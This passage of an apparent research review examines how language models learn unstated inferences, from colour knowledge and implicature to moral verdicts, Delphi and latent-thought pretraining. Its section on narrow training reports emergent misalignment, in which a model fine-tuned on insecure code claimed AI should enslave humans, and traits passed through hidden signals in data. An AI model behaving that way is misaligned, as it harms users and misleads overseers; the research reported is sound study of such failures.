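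*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes a third position, from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks researchers should settle the question by examining what models represent internally. The entailment test in the 2024 study by Merrill and colleagues is a small step in this direction. When they applied it to copies of one model saved at different points in training, the scores kept improving, with a sharp rise after about a billion tokens.

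### What people born blind know about appearance

Colour is a convenient test because people can't learn it by touch, so someone blind from birth has to learn about it from language. John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought such a person would have at best a shallow knowledge of colour.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups, one of 20 people and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and did further tasks on shape and texture. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

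The blind participants' answers made more sense as inferences from what kind of animal it was and where it lived than as memories of what sighted people had told them, such as that elephants are grey. For example, they tended to give bats the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. If they had been remembering descriptions, the blind and sighted groups should have agreed most on whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. The researchers found that this was colour, on which the groups agreed least. In a press text on Medical Xpress (2019), Bedny said that lions and elephants are part of a culture that blind people share, and that blind people infer how animals look from what people say.

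Stated facts may still be useful to blind people despite this result. Although colour is easy to name, speakers may rarely mention it because they assume that everyone knows it. But the participants had clearly learned a good deal about shape and texture without depending on descriptions of them, and the argument for written steps leaves out this kind of learning.

Newer work confirms that the blind participants' knowledge had gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a 2025 study, notes that both blind and sighted participants had judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. It also describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual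 Representation Differences*, also from 2025, blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge but differed in the details, especially about animals.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has that colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They explained this in similar ways and made similar predictions about invented objects. The blind participants had apparently learned more from language about why objects have the colours they do than about which colours those are.

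This distinction may carry over to morality. Many other things a learner knows support the explanation of why people object to poisoning, as they do the explanation of why stop signs are all one colour. Which hand to eat with, or whether to bring wine to a dinner, is more like the colour of the sign itself. The comparison is limited because a language model has had none of the experience that supposedly teaches moral norms, whereas people born blind have had most of it, since they feel pain and have families who scold them.

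### Colour in language models

For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and turned the ratings into a colour distribution for every object. Most people would call a carrot orange, an apple red or green, and a shirt any colour. The researchers also counted how often a colour word comes directly before each object's name in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers gave a colour for about 6 percent of mentions of single-colour objects such as carrots, and 20 percent of mentions of objects such as shirts. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

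The language models that Paik and colleagues tested had picked up the same bias. The predictions of these models, which included versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (an older model that fills in missing words), were closer to the distorted colours in text than to people's ratings. They also tested CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and found that this visual training reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, reached much the same conclusion for a wider set of properties, including shape, material and size. They also found that larger models did no better, and concluded that the solution lay in the data.

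That conclusion about size didn't last long, because the models in both studies were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the colour test on much larger ones. The models had to continue a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the 11 colour words. These are the results for the 198 single-colour objects, whose colours people should have least reason to mention:

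| Source of the answer | Most typical colour correct |
|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | 43.9% |
| GPT-2, best version | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 80.8% |

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 and PaLM were given five solved examples first. GPT-2 and RoBERTa weren't, but these older models had the advantage that Paik's team had tried ten wordings for each object and kept the best result. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 still got 71 percent right, but PaLM got only 53 percent. The researchers also checked ten of the largest PaLM's errors on these objects and judged only one to be a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. On all 521 objects, the best model got 65 percent right and the word counts got 36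 percent.

The largest models also agreed more closely with people than with the word counts, so they weren't simply repeating the most common phrase. The smaller models agreed more closely with the counts. The largest models may still have read the answer somewhere, because the counts include only colour words right next to the object. A children's book explaining why ripe bananas turn yellow would not be counted. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues raise this possibility, and also the possibility that models learned how people use "most". Either way, the models learned the colour from ordinary text, without anyone adding the sentences that people leave out.

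Later work finds that models learn some parts of human concepts from text much better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Agreement was highest on features that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. It was lower on sensory features and lowest on features related to body movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual features. If the same pattern holds for moral talk, a model should learn that poisoning is bad more easily than what a slap feels like, and most moral verdicts don't seem to require knowing that feeling.

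### Second-language learners and implied meaning

Someone who moves to another country as an adult has a body, a childhood and a full set of manners, but lacks the local social experience. Lawrence Bouton, a linguist at the University of Illinois, gave newly arrived international students a test of implicatures in American English, and they often chose different interpretations from Americans. In *Conversational implicature in a second language: Learned slowly when not deliberately taught* (1994), he reported that students who had been in the country for four and a half years interpreted most of the remarks as Americans did, without having had lessons on the subject.

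The implicatures that students still found difficult after a year or two were mostly formulaic. For example, someone answers a question with "Is the Pope Catholic?" to mean that the answer is obviously yes, or praises an essay's typing because they have nothing good to say about the rest. When Bouton's group taught these formulas in class, students improved quickly. Lessons did little for implicatures that depend only on relevance, such as the one about the garage round the corner. Students already understood these fairly well or had to work them out from each situation.

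Researchers have compared teaching methods more generally through meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies. They report an effect size d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. In *Effects of L2 Instruction on Interlanguage Pragmatic Development*, Jeon and Kaya (2006) pooled 13 studies of pragmatics teaching. Lessons that explained the rules had an average effect of about 0.70, compared with about 0.44 for lessons that only gave learners examples or practice. With so few studies, the estimates were too uncertain to establish that explaining the rules worked better. Plonsky and Zhuang (2019) found a large benefit of instruction in a bigger meta-analysis.

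The tests may exaggerate the advantage of explanation. *Effectiveness of L2 Instruction* (Norris and Ortega, 2000), an influential meta-analysis covering mostly grammar, found effect sizes of 1.13 for explicit teaching and 0.54 for implicit teaching. But Norris and Ortega warned that most of the studies had used tasks that let learners apply a stated rule directly, such as choosing the correct form, and that few had measured spontaneous speech. A student who has just learned the rule for polite requests will probably pick the polite one from a list of four, but she may not follow the rule when her landlord phones. A similar problem could affect models that learn from written steps of moral reasoning and then take a test in the same format.

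Second-language learners also bring norms from home, and an explanation can tell them where the new ones differ. So the studies support explanation as a way to learn faster, for people who can relate it to a social life they already have. They don't show that explanation is necessary, since Bouton's students mostly learned the norms without it.

### How well models resolve implicature

When a man is asked whether he left fingerprints and replies that he wore gloves, he means no. Ruis and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could identify the implied yes or no in exchanges like this one, where guessing would give 50 percent. People got about 86 percent right. Models that were only pretrained mostly scored between 50 and 60 percent, as did models fine-tuned on ordinary dialogue or standard language tasks. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions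 written for individual examples did much better. GPT-4, added in a later version of the paper, came within a few points of people, and matched the human average when it saw worked examples and reasoned before answering.

The pretrained models' poor scores are hard to interpret as evidence for special training, because these models had learned to continue text and hadn't been trained to answer questions correctly. *To Dissect an Octopus* makes this point with BERT, another older model, which fills in missing words. BERT's top guess for "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". It may not have understood "not", or it may just not have been trained to make the sentence true. Some of the pretrained models in the implicature test improved markedly after seeing a few solved examples. That is far too few to learn implicature from scratch, so these models were probably already better at it than their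 first scores suggested.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave models and people short stories with multiple-choice questions on seven phenomena, including indirect requests, irony, metaphor and deceit. The best models were accurate on many of them, and their mistakes resembled people's. Their wrong answers tended to take the remark literally rather than merely repeat words from the story. The models had more trouble where the meaning depends on someone violating a social expectation, as in humour and irony.

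More recent work separates the stages of training more clearly. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, some after pretraining only, some after fine-tuning, and some after further training on people's preferences. Each item gave two plausible things a speaker could have said, and the model had to infer what the speaker meant and explain why someone would choose one over the other. Pretrained models were already noticeably sensitive to such differences, and this sensitivity increased with model size and the amount of training text. Models improved further with fine-tuning and preference training.

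Those later stages still complicate the evidence, because developers rarely publish all their fine-tuning data, which may well include people explaining what a remark implies. The results for pretrained models therefore matter most here, though their training text also contains some explanations of this kind, in grammar books, reviews of novels and forum threads about what somebody's text message meant. Nobody has trained a large model on text without any of these explanations. So a model can learn from text to make inferences that a particular passage leaves unstated, but it's harder to say what it could learn if nobody ever stated such inferences anywhere.

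Still, the claim that somebody must write moral inferences out for models is too strong. Large models learned the colour of bananas from text that mostly mentions green ones, and blind people worked out what a bat's skin is like. A better case for writing things down would start from what these learners found hard, which was mostly arbitrary and local, like the colour of a stop sign or the point of a question about the Pope. A reader can't derive these from anything else, and a single sentence may replace a great deal of exposure. That sentence has to state the convention. A guest who doesn't know that her hosts expect a thank-you note needs somebody to tell her, and can then probably work out on her own that not sending one was rude.

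## Training models on moral verdicts without reasons

A model trained only on moral verdicts has to infer what the verdicts have in common. Similarly, a guest who has never heard of thank-you notes might work out the custom by noticing who gets invited back.

Situations with the same moral label may have nothing in common on the surface. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" with "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". (The same group later published the detergent example.) Both situations come from Social Chemistry, a large dataset of everyday situations and rules of thumb, and both have the label for undermining authority, though they have no words in common.

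After pretraining, a model probably places the party near cakes and balloons, and the weed near other drugs. Fine-tuning then has to bring the two situations together to give them the same label. Liu and colleagues predict that a model will label a new situation correctly only if it has learned from a very similar one. They call this mismatch between word patterns and the pragmatic nature of morality the "pragmatic dilemma" and conclude that it is the main obstacle to teaching models moral reasoning by current methods.

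### The evidence for the pragmatic dilemma

Liu and colleagues began by comparing moral classification with sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Words like "dreadful" and "delightful" settle many such cases wherever they occur. The moral tasks, drawn from Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, were to name the moral foundation behind a situation or a rule of thumb. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 7,500 randomly chosen examples in ten passes. On the rules of thumb, BERT soon labelled nearly all the training examples correctly but did much worse on new ones. It generalized far better on film reviews.

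They then increased the number of training examples in steps, from 1,000 to 210,000. Because sentiment has only two labels, they regrouped the moral foundations into two classes to make the comparison fairer. Accuracy on new film reviews rose to nearly 100 percent. It didn't improve on Social Chemistry and improved only slightly on the Moral Integrity Corpus.

These curves show that more examples of the same kind didn't help BERT, but they don't show why. BERT dates from 2018, and the version tested has about 110 million parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as the largest PaLM. Small models also failed the colour test that the largest models mostly passed.

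Disputed labels could produce a flat curve too. Suppose a classifier picks the right one of two labels with probability a, while the test set itself has the wrong label with probability q. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

With q = 0.25, even a perfect classifier (a = 1) scores only 75 percent, and more training data can't raise that. Annotators agree poorly on moral foundations, so some ceiling of this kind seems likely. Liu and colleagues argue that the tasks can't simply be too hard, since BERT learned its training examples almost perfectly. But a network of that size can also memorise 7,500 randomly assigned labels.

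Their example, "kicking a kid out of his birthday party," omits who did it and why. If the boy had hit another guest and his father sent him to his room, the father was exercising authority. If the other children threw him out, care or fairness seems a better label. Liu and colleagues suggest that Social Chemistry had the flatter curve because its situations are shorter, and shorter descriptions leave out more of what a reader needs to judge them.

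A moral foundation is also part of a reason, so these experiments tested whether BERT could identify the concern behind a situation. A model could fail at that and still correctly classify hiding the weed as wrong.

### Adding a label before the verdict

The same study looked at verdicts more directly by fine-tuning two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on 10,000 samples. Some versions learned to give only the verdict. Others learned to write the moral foundation, a rule of thumb or both before the verdict, and had to produce these themselves when tested. For example, one situation is about reminding a coworker to pay for crashing into your car. Its foundation is fairness, its rule of thumb is that people should pay for repairs when they crash into someone's car, and its verdict is "You should."

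Liu and colleagues scored the verdicts with Rouge-1, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. These are the results for Mistral:

| What the model wrote before the verdict | Social Chemistry | Moral Integrity Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

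Naming the foundation first doubled the score on one dataset and more than quadrupled it on the other. It also improved the rules of thumb Mistral wrote when the rule was the final answer. But with Llama, the gain on Social Chemistry disappeared.

Rouge-1 is a poor measure of moral judgment because it counts shared words, and "You shouldn't" and "It's wrong" share none, although they condemn the same act. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, every version scored zero for shared two-word sequences, which suggests that the reference verdicts were single words. If so, a model that always gave the most common verdict would presumably score far above 0.071. The verdict-only version may have answered in the wrong form more often than it misjudged the situation.

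To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm to look for the training examples that support each test answer. A model represents every example internally as a long list of numbers. The algorithm measures how similar a test case's list is to those of the training examples, and how that similarity relates to the probability the model gives the correct answer. The researchers concluded that the extra labels helped because new cases resembled the training examples, much as in sentiment analysis, so the pragmatic dilemma remained.

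Even for sentiment, only about half of the supporting examples had the same label as the test case. With two labels, examples chosen at random would match about as often, so it's hard to tell what kind of support the algorithm had found.

Another weakness of the conclusion is that a model can represent two cases similarly even when their wording differs. If a model represented both the party and the weed partly in terms of who is defying whom, its representations of them would be similar in the relevant respect, and generalizing from one to the other would be what the developer wanted. BERT's failure doesn't settle whether larger models form such representations.

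### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known attempt to teach a model morality from examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a system for predicting people's moral judgments. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model already trained to answer common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments. Most of these judgments were derived from Social Chemistry, and they came mainly from educated white Americans.

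Delphi's answers matched people's judgments on 92.8 percent of new examples from the same collection. Its accuracy was 86.9 percent with a thousandth of the training data and rose steadily to 93.2 percent with all of it, which cut the errors by about half. The flat curve that Liu and colleagues found on Social Chemistry therefore isn't a general limit on what models can learn from that dataset, at least when the task is to give a verdict. The high accuracy with so little data suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was in the model before moral training began.

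Examples from the same collection can resemble each other closely, so Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add context to an act. Delphi's accuracy on these was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. These descriptions share most of their words, so they would have been hard to separate by matching wording alone.

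GPT-4's answers matched people's on 79.5 percent of items from the collection when it was given no examples first. The researchers take this to mean that general training isn't enough, but the comparison favours Delphi, which had learned the collection's own conventions for what counts as good, bad or a matter of choice. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when it was given 30 examples, and far stronger models have appeared since.

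Delphi's training also included more than bare verdicts. In about 478,000 of its training items, the task is to judge whether a rule of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", is correct. Its verdicts often hint at the reason too. "It's dangerous" and "it's rude" both express disapproval of an act, but for different reasons. Still, nobody gave Delphi the steps from an act to its consequence and then to the verdict.

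Delphi's mistakes suggest that it sometimes learned the wrong thing from its examples. After the Allen Institute for AI put it online, visitors quickly found odd answers. Nautilus reported that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to the Carnegie Council, it rated $15 million as an acceptable amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Early versions also struggled with illegal acts. In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers say being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

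Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. This may be because its training data contains many cases in which a good purpose excuses a bad act. A model could learn from these that a benefit makes a verdict more lenient without learning to compare the benefit with the harm.

Delphi also labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. When the researchers tested it on basic human rights for 213 social groups, it got 1.3 percent of the statements wrong, most often for poor or homeless people. When they wrote that a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it, the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of Delphi's apparent prejudice may therefore have come from treating statements about rights as descriptions of how the world is.

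The team tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on additional, corrected judgments for about 78,000 queries from the public website, chosen largely because they concerned race, gender and other social identities. This reduced the human-rights errors from 1.3 to 0.7 percent without adding any reasons. The second was a version that splits a situation into parts, applies explicit rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent set of judgments. It improved accuracy by 3.7 percent on difficult queries from the website but reduced it by 2 percent on the ordinary collection. Explicit reasoning helped most with unusual cases, where the model had fewer similar examples to learn from.

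### Rules that no training example states

We can't tell from Delphi's accuracy whether it learned general rules or many particular ones. Experiments with artificial data can distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers know the hidden rule. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave cities made-up names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict how far each was from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training example named the hidden city or its country.

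They then asked the model directly to name the city. Across five hidden cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, it was right 56 percent of the time. It could also answer questions about the local food. The model had combined thousands of distances with geography it already knew, without writing out any intermediate reasoning.

In another task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of functions with random names. One training example might show that a function turns 19 into 6. After enough examples, the model could often write the function's definition, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down. It could also work backwards from an output to an input. The same research group trained models on single coin flips, and these models could usually tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent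 confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model couldn't do it by remembering one or two examples.

In the same way, a model could presumably find what connects the verdicts on detergent, bleach and paint thinner. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a model can't learn an inference unless somebody writes it down.

It is less certain how far this ability extends to morality. The hidden rules were simple, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. Most tasks also gave each hidden fact a name, such as "City 50337", which marked it as something to learn about. Moral training sets usually have no such marker. In the task closest to this, the model saw mixed outputs from two unnamed functions. It learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly, though better than chance, when asked which functions had produced them. A model may similarly learn to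 predict moral verdicts well but describe the rule behind them badly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks compared. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later paper in the same direction, notes that models can also describe a behaviour developers have trained them to show.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Models can also learn things their developers never meant to teach. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The training examples contained no moral views and no reasons for writing bad code. Yet some of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions included claims that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaving against human interests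 or intentions.

According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The selection makes the effect look larger than it usually is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was only 6 percent on the 48 questions the original team chose in advance.

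In a post on the Alignment Forum, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that two comparison groups didn't become misaligned: models trained on secure code, and models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. It also mattered whether the assistant was helping someone who wanted flawed code or quietly giving it to someone who didn't. In the second case, the deceit is never stated in the training examples, but a person reading them would infer it, and the model's behaviour changed as though it had made a similar inference.

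There are other explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that behaved better at first deteriorated more. But erosion alone does not easily explain why educational code does so little damage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of explanation: the training strengthens a misaligned character already present in the model, the data imply a bad intention, or something about the training process itself is responsible. Researchers have supported each with different data and models, so nobody knows which is right.

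The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In 71 percent of the cases where it occurred, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. A developer can therefore sometimes teach a narrow behaviour without also producing the broad one.

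The kinds of bad behaviour that spread also depend on the fine-tuning data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abuse. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so a test for toxic language alone might miss a model that had become deceptive.

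*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an even stranger result. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate number sequences. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, even though a person checking those sequences would have found nothing objectionable. This is good evidence that training data can carry unstated structure, but probably not of anything like moral inference.

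### Choosing between rules that fit the same verdicts

Suppose a training set condemns hiding weed from one's mother, skipping school and swearing at a teacher. A model could learn that defying authority is wrong, or that whatever teenagers do is wrong. Call these rules R₁ and R₂, and the verdicts D. Bayes' rule gives

P(R₁ | D) ÷ P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) ÷ P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) ÷ P(R₂)]

If both rules predict every verdict, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so the learner's preference between them stays what it was before training, even after ten thousand more such verdicts. Real models don't calculate this exactly, but their state before training does seem to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

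Examples on which the rules give different verdicts, such as a teenager practising the guitar or an official ignoring a court order, would be more useful for training. Delphi's training provides some evidence that such contrasts help. A mixture that included both plain acts, such as speaking, and acts in context, such as speaking loudly in a library, produced 89.7 percent accuracy, compared with 87.1 percent for a training set seven times larger that contained only plain acts. Written reasons could also distinguish two rules, perhaps with fewer examples, but only if the model's verdicts come to depend on the reasons.

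## Stating reasons in pretraining text and in developers' alignment training

When two rules fit the same verdicts, a model could learn from a written reason which one its developers mean. Some researchers insert such reasons into the web pages used in pretraining, to restore what the writers thought but didn't write down. Others add them later in training, to the much smaller collections of text used to teach a chat assistant how to behave.

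### Restoring the thoughts behind a web page

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a piece of writing as the compressed result of a longer thought process. One of its examples is a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called GPT-4 "humanity's butterfly". He was comparing how GPT-4 learned from a huge amount of human writing to how caterpillars turn nutrients into butterflies. A person who reads the remark slowly can work this out. Ruan and colleagues suggest that working out the thinking behind a text may be one reason why people learn more than models do from the same amount of text.

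They call the text X and the thoughts behind it Z, and describe writing as

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

The first factor is the probability that somebody has these thoughts, and the second is the probability that a person who has them writes this text. An ordinary language model learns only p(X), the sum of p(Z, X) over every train of thought that could have led to the text. Ruan and colleagues train a model to produce the thoughts first and then the text. Since web pages don't include their authors' thoughts, they need a way to guess Z from X, which they write as q(Z | X).

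The researchers split each page into chunks of about eight sentences. At first, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini infers the background knowledge and reasoning that each chunk leaves out and writes them down as a "thought". For example, one page on a statistical method tells readers to shift their data so that the average is zero, and the inserted thought explains that the method would otherwise find misleading patterns. The researchers place each thought before or after its chunk at random, with equal probability. The model being trained learns p(Z, X), the joint distribution of thoughts and text, from thoughts that come before their chunks, and learns to infer thoughts itself from those that come after.

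Ruan and colleagues tested this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 480 million tokens of mostly mathematical web text. They gave each version a training budget of 8 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Additional training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
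| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's rewordings of the pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Rewordings that include reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The pages with inferred thoughts inserted | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The rise from 5.7 to 25.4 percent overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline model was trained repeatedly on the original pages, without any text from GPT-4o-mini. A fairer comparison is with training on the reworded pages with reasoning steps, which produces most of the same gain. The rest seems to depend on keeping each thought separate from the text but next to the chunk it explains. When the researchers removed this separation and mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks, the scores fell to 22.4 on MATH and 20.2 on GSM8K.

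### How a model improves its own guesses

A model that depends on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts may never become much better than GPT-4o-mini. Ruan and colleagues therefore let TinyLlama take over after an initial round of training. For every chunk, it writes four candidate thoughts and gives each one the weight

w = p(Z, X) ÷ q(Z | X)

It then picks one candidate thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The weight is high for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the text easy to predict. Dividing by q corrects for the model's tendency to generate some thoughts more often than others. The researchers train a new model on the chosen thoughts, and that model writes the thoughts for the next round.

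Suppose the text is a person's "disagree" in reply to the detergent advice, and the model has written two candidates. The probabilities are invented:

| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent makes people ill | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Detergent is expensive | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The model keeps the first thought with probability 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80 percent. This works because a person who worries about illness is more likely to say "disagree" than one who worries about the price. But "disagree" doesn't help a model tell harm from disgust any more than it helps a human listener, so a model that attributes most objections to care will keep writing that reason into its own training text. Ruan and colleagues warn that such training may amplify biases.

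Accuracy on MATH improved over three rounds and then levelled off, well above that of models trained only on the original pages. On GSM8K, accuracy fell over the rounds unless the researchers fine-tuned the model on its training problems. They suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding the ordinary language of the word problems. If so, this would be a serious drawback to using the method to improve pragmatic inference.

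Nobody knows what the people who wrote these web pages were thinking, so Ruan and colleagues couldn't check the thoughts themselves. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such a check possible for conversations with chatbots. Its 1,058 participants used chatbots for tasks they chose themselves and privately noted why they sent a message or what they thought of a reply. One user asked for help preparing for a trip without mentioning that she was anxious because she had little experience of travelling abroad.

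Jin and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer these thoughts from the conversations. Another model rated each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the user had written. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, so the guesses were only partly right. Often several reasons fitted the same message, and the right one depended on something the user hadn't mentioned. Models predicted the user's next message better when they could read the notes, which shows that the notes contained new information.

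The notes include only thoughts that users were aware of, and reasons for common moral verdicts may be easier to guess than reasons for planning a trip. Still, the study is a good reason to treat an inferred thought as a plausible explanation that a model composed. Such an explanation may help in training even if the author never had the thought.

### Beyond mathematics

Later work has used much more text. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary documents and the other on about a third as many documents, each followed by a commentary in which another model imitated an expert thinking through the text. The model trained with commentaries solved 50.1 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 19.2 percent for the other. It also did better on general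 knowledge, though the commentaries tended to be longest for mathematics and physics. Because the commentaries imitate a reader, the gains don't depend on correctly recovering what the author thought.

Court opinions are closer to moral reasoning. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) took 150,000 passages from American court opinions and had Gemma2-9B-it write the thoughts of each passage's writer. They then trained Gemma2-9B, a model of the same size, so a much stronger teacher is less likely to explain the gains. They did the same with passages from scientific and mathematical web pages.

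Training on the legal passages alone produced 66.7 percent accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Adding the thoughts raised this to 68.1 percent. The largest improvement was in science and mathematics, from 66.2 to 68.3 percent, while the humanities rose from 57.8 to 59.0 percent. The model probably learned a general habit of working through questions more than anything specific to law.

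One of their examples also shows that an inserted thought may add little. In the original passage, a court explains that it will remove details of two companies' bids from its decision because competitors could use them. In the inserted thought, the writer hesitates, recalls that an order protects the information, and then realises that competitors could use it. Most of that reasoning is already in the passage. Judges have to give reasons, so a court opinion leaves much less unstated than a remark like "that's awful".

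Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used general web pages, which are more relevant to everyday inference. They trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text and measured how well the models predicted other web pages. When a larger model had inserted 32 explanations into each page, the small model did as well as it would have with an estimated 1.8 times as much real text. But the estimate was still 1.64 times when 32 rewordings of each page were joined into one long document, and 1.48 times when the rewordings were used as separate documents. Much of the gain therefore came from training on the same content in more forms, rather than from the added reasons.

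The method is also spreading to other training stages and purposes. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) describe a stage that Meta adds between pretraining and fine-tuning. A stronger model inserts thoughts into the training text, and reinforcement learning then rewards the trained model for useful thoughts. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) reconstructs the planning behind 1.8 million scientific papers and reports that models trained on these reconstructions write better, with no loss in general reasoning.

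Almost none of this work tests whether a model can tell when a missing "thank you" counts as an insult. Better mathematical reasoning may not help much with that. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and finds that the reasoning models are generally no better at working out what other people believe, want or feel.

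The most relevant result comes from fine-tuning. *Understand the Implication* (2025) presents a dataset of implicatures, each with a written explanation of the correct interpretation and another arguing for a plausible wrong one. Training on these explanations improved accuracy by 11 percentage points over training on labels alone, across three model families. This supports the proposal to write out pragmatic inferences, at least when a model is learning one well-defined task.

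### Deliberative alignment

Unlike someone who annotates a web page, developers of chat assistants don't have to guess an author's reasons, because they decide what they want the assistant to do and why. Several publish long documents about this, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about such written policies before it answers. The main steps are:

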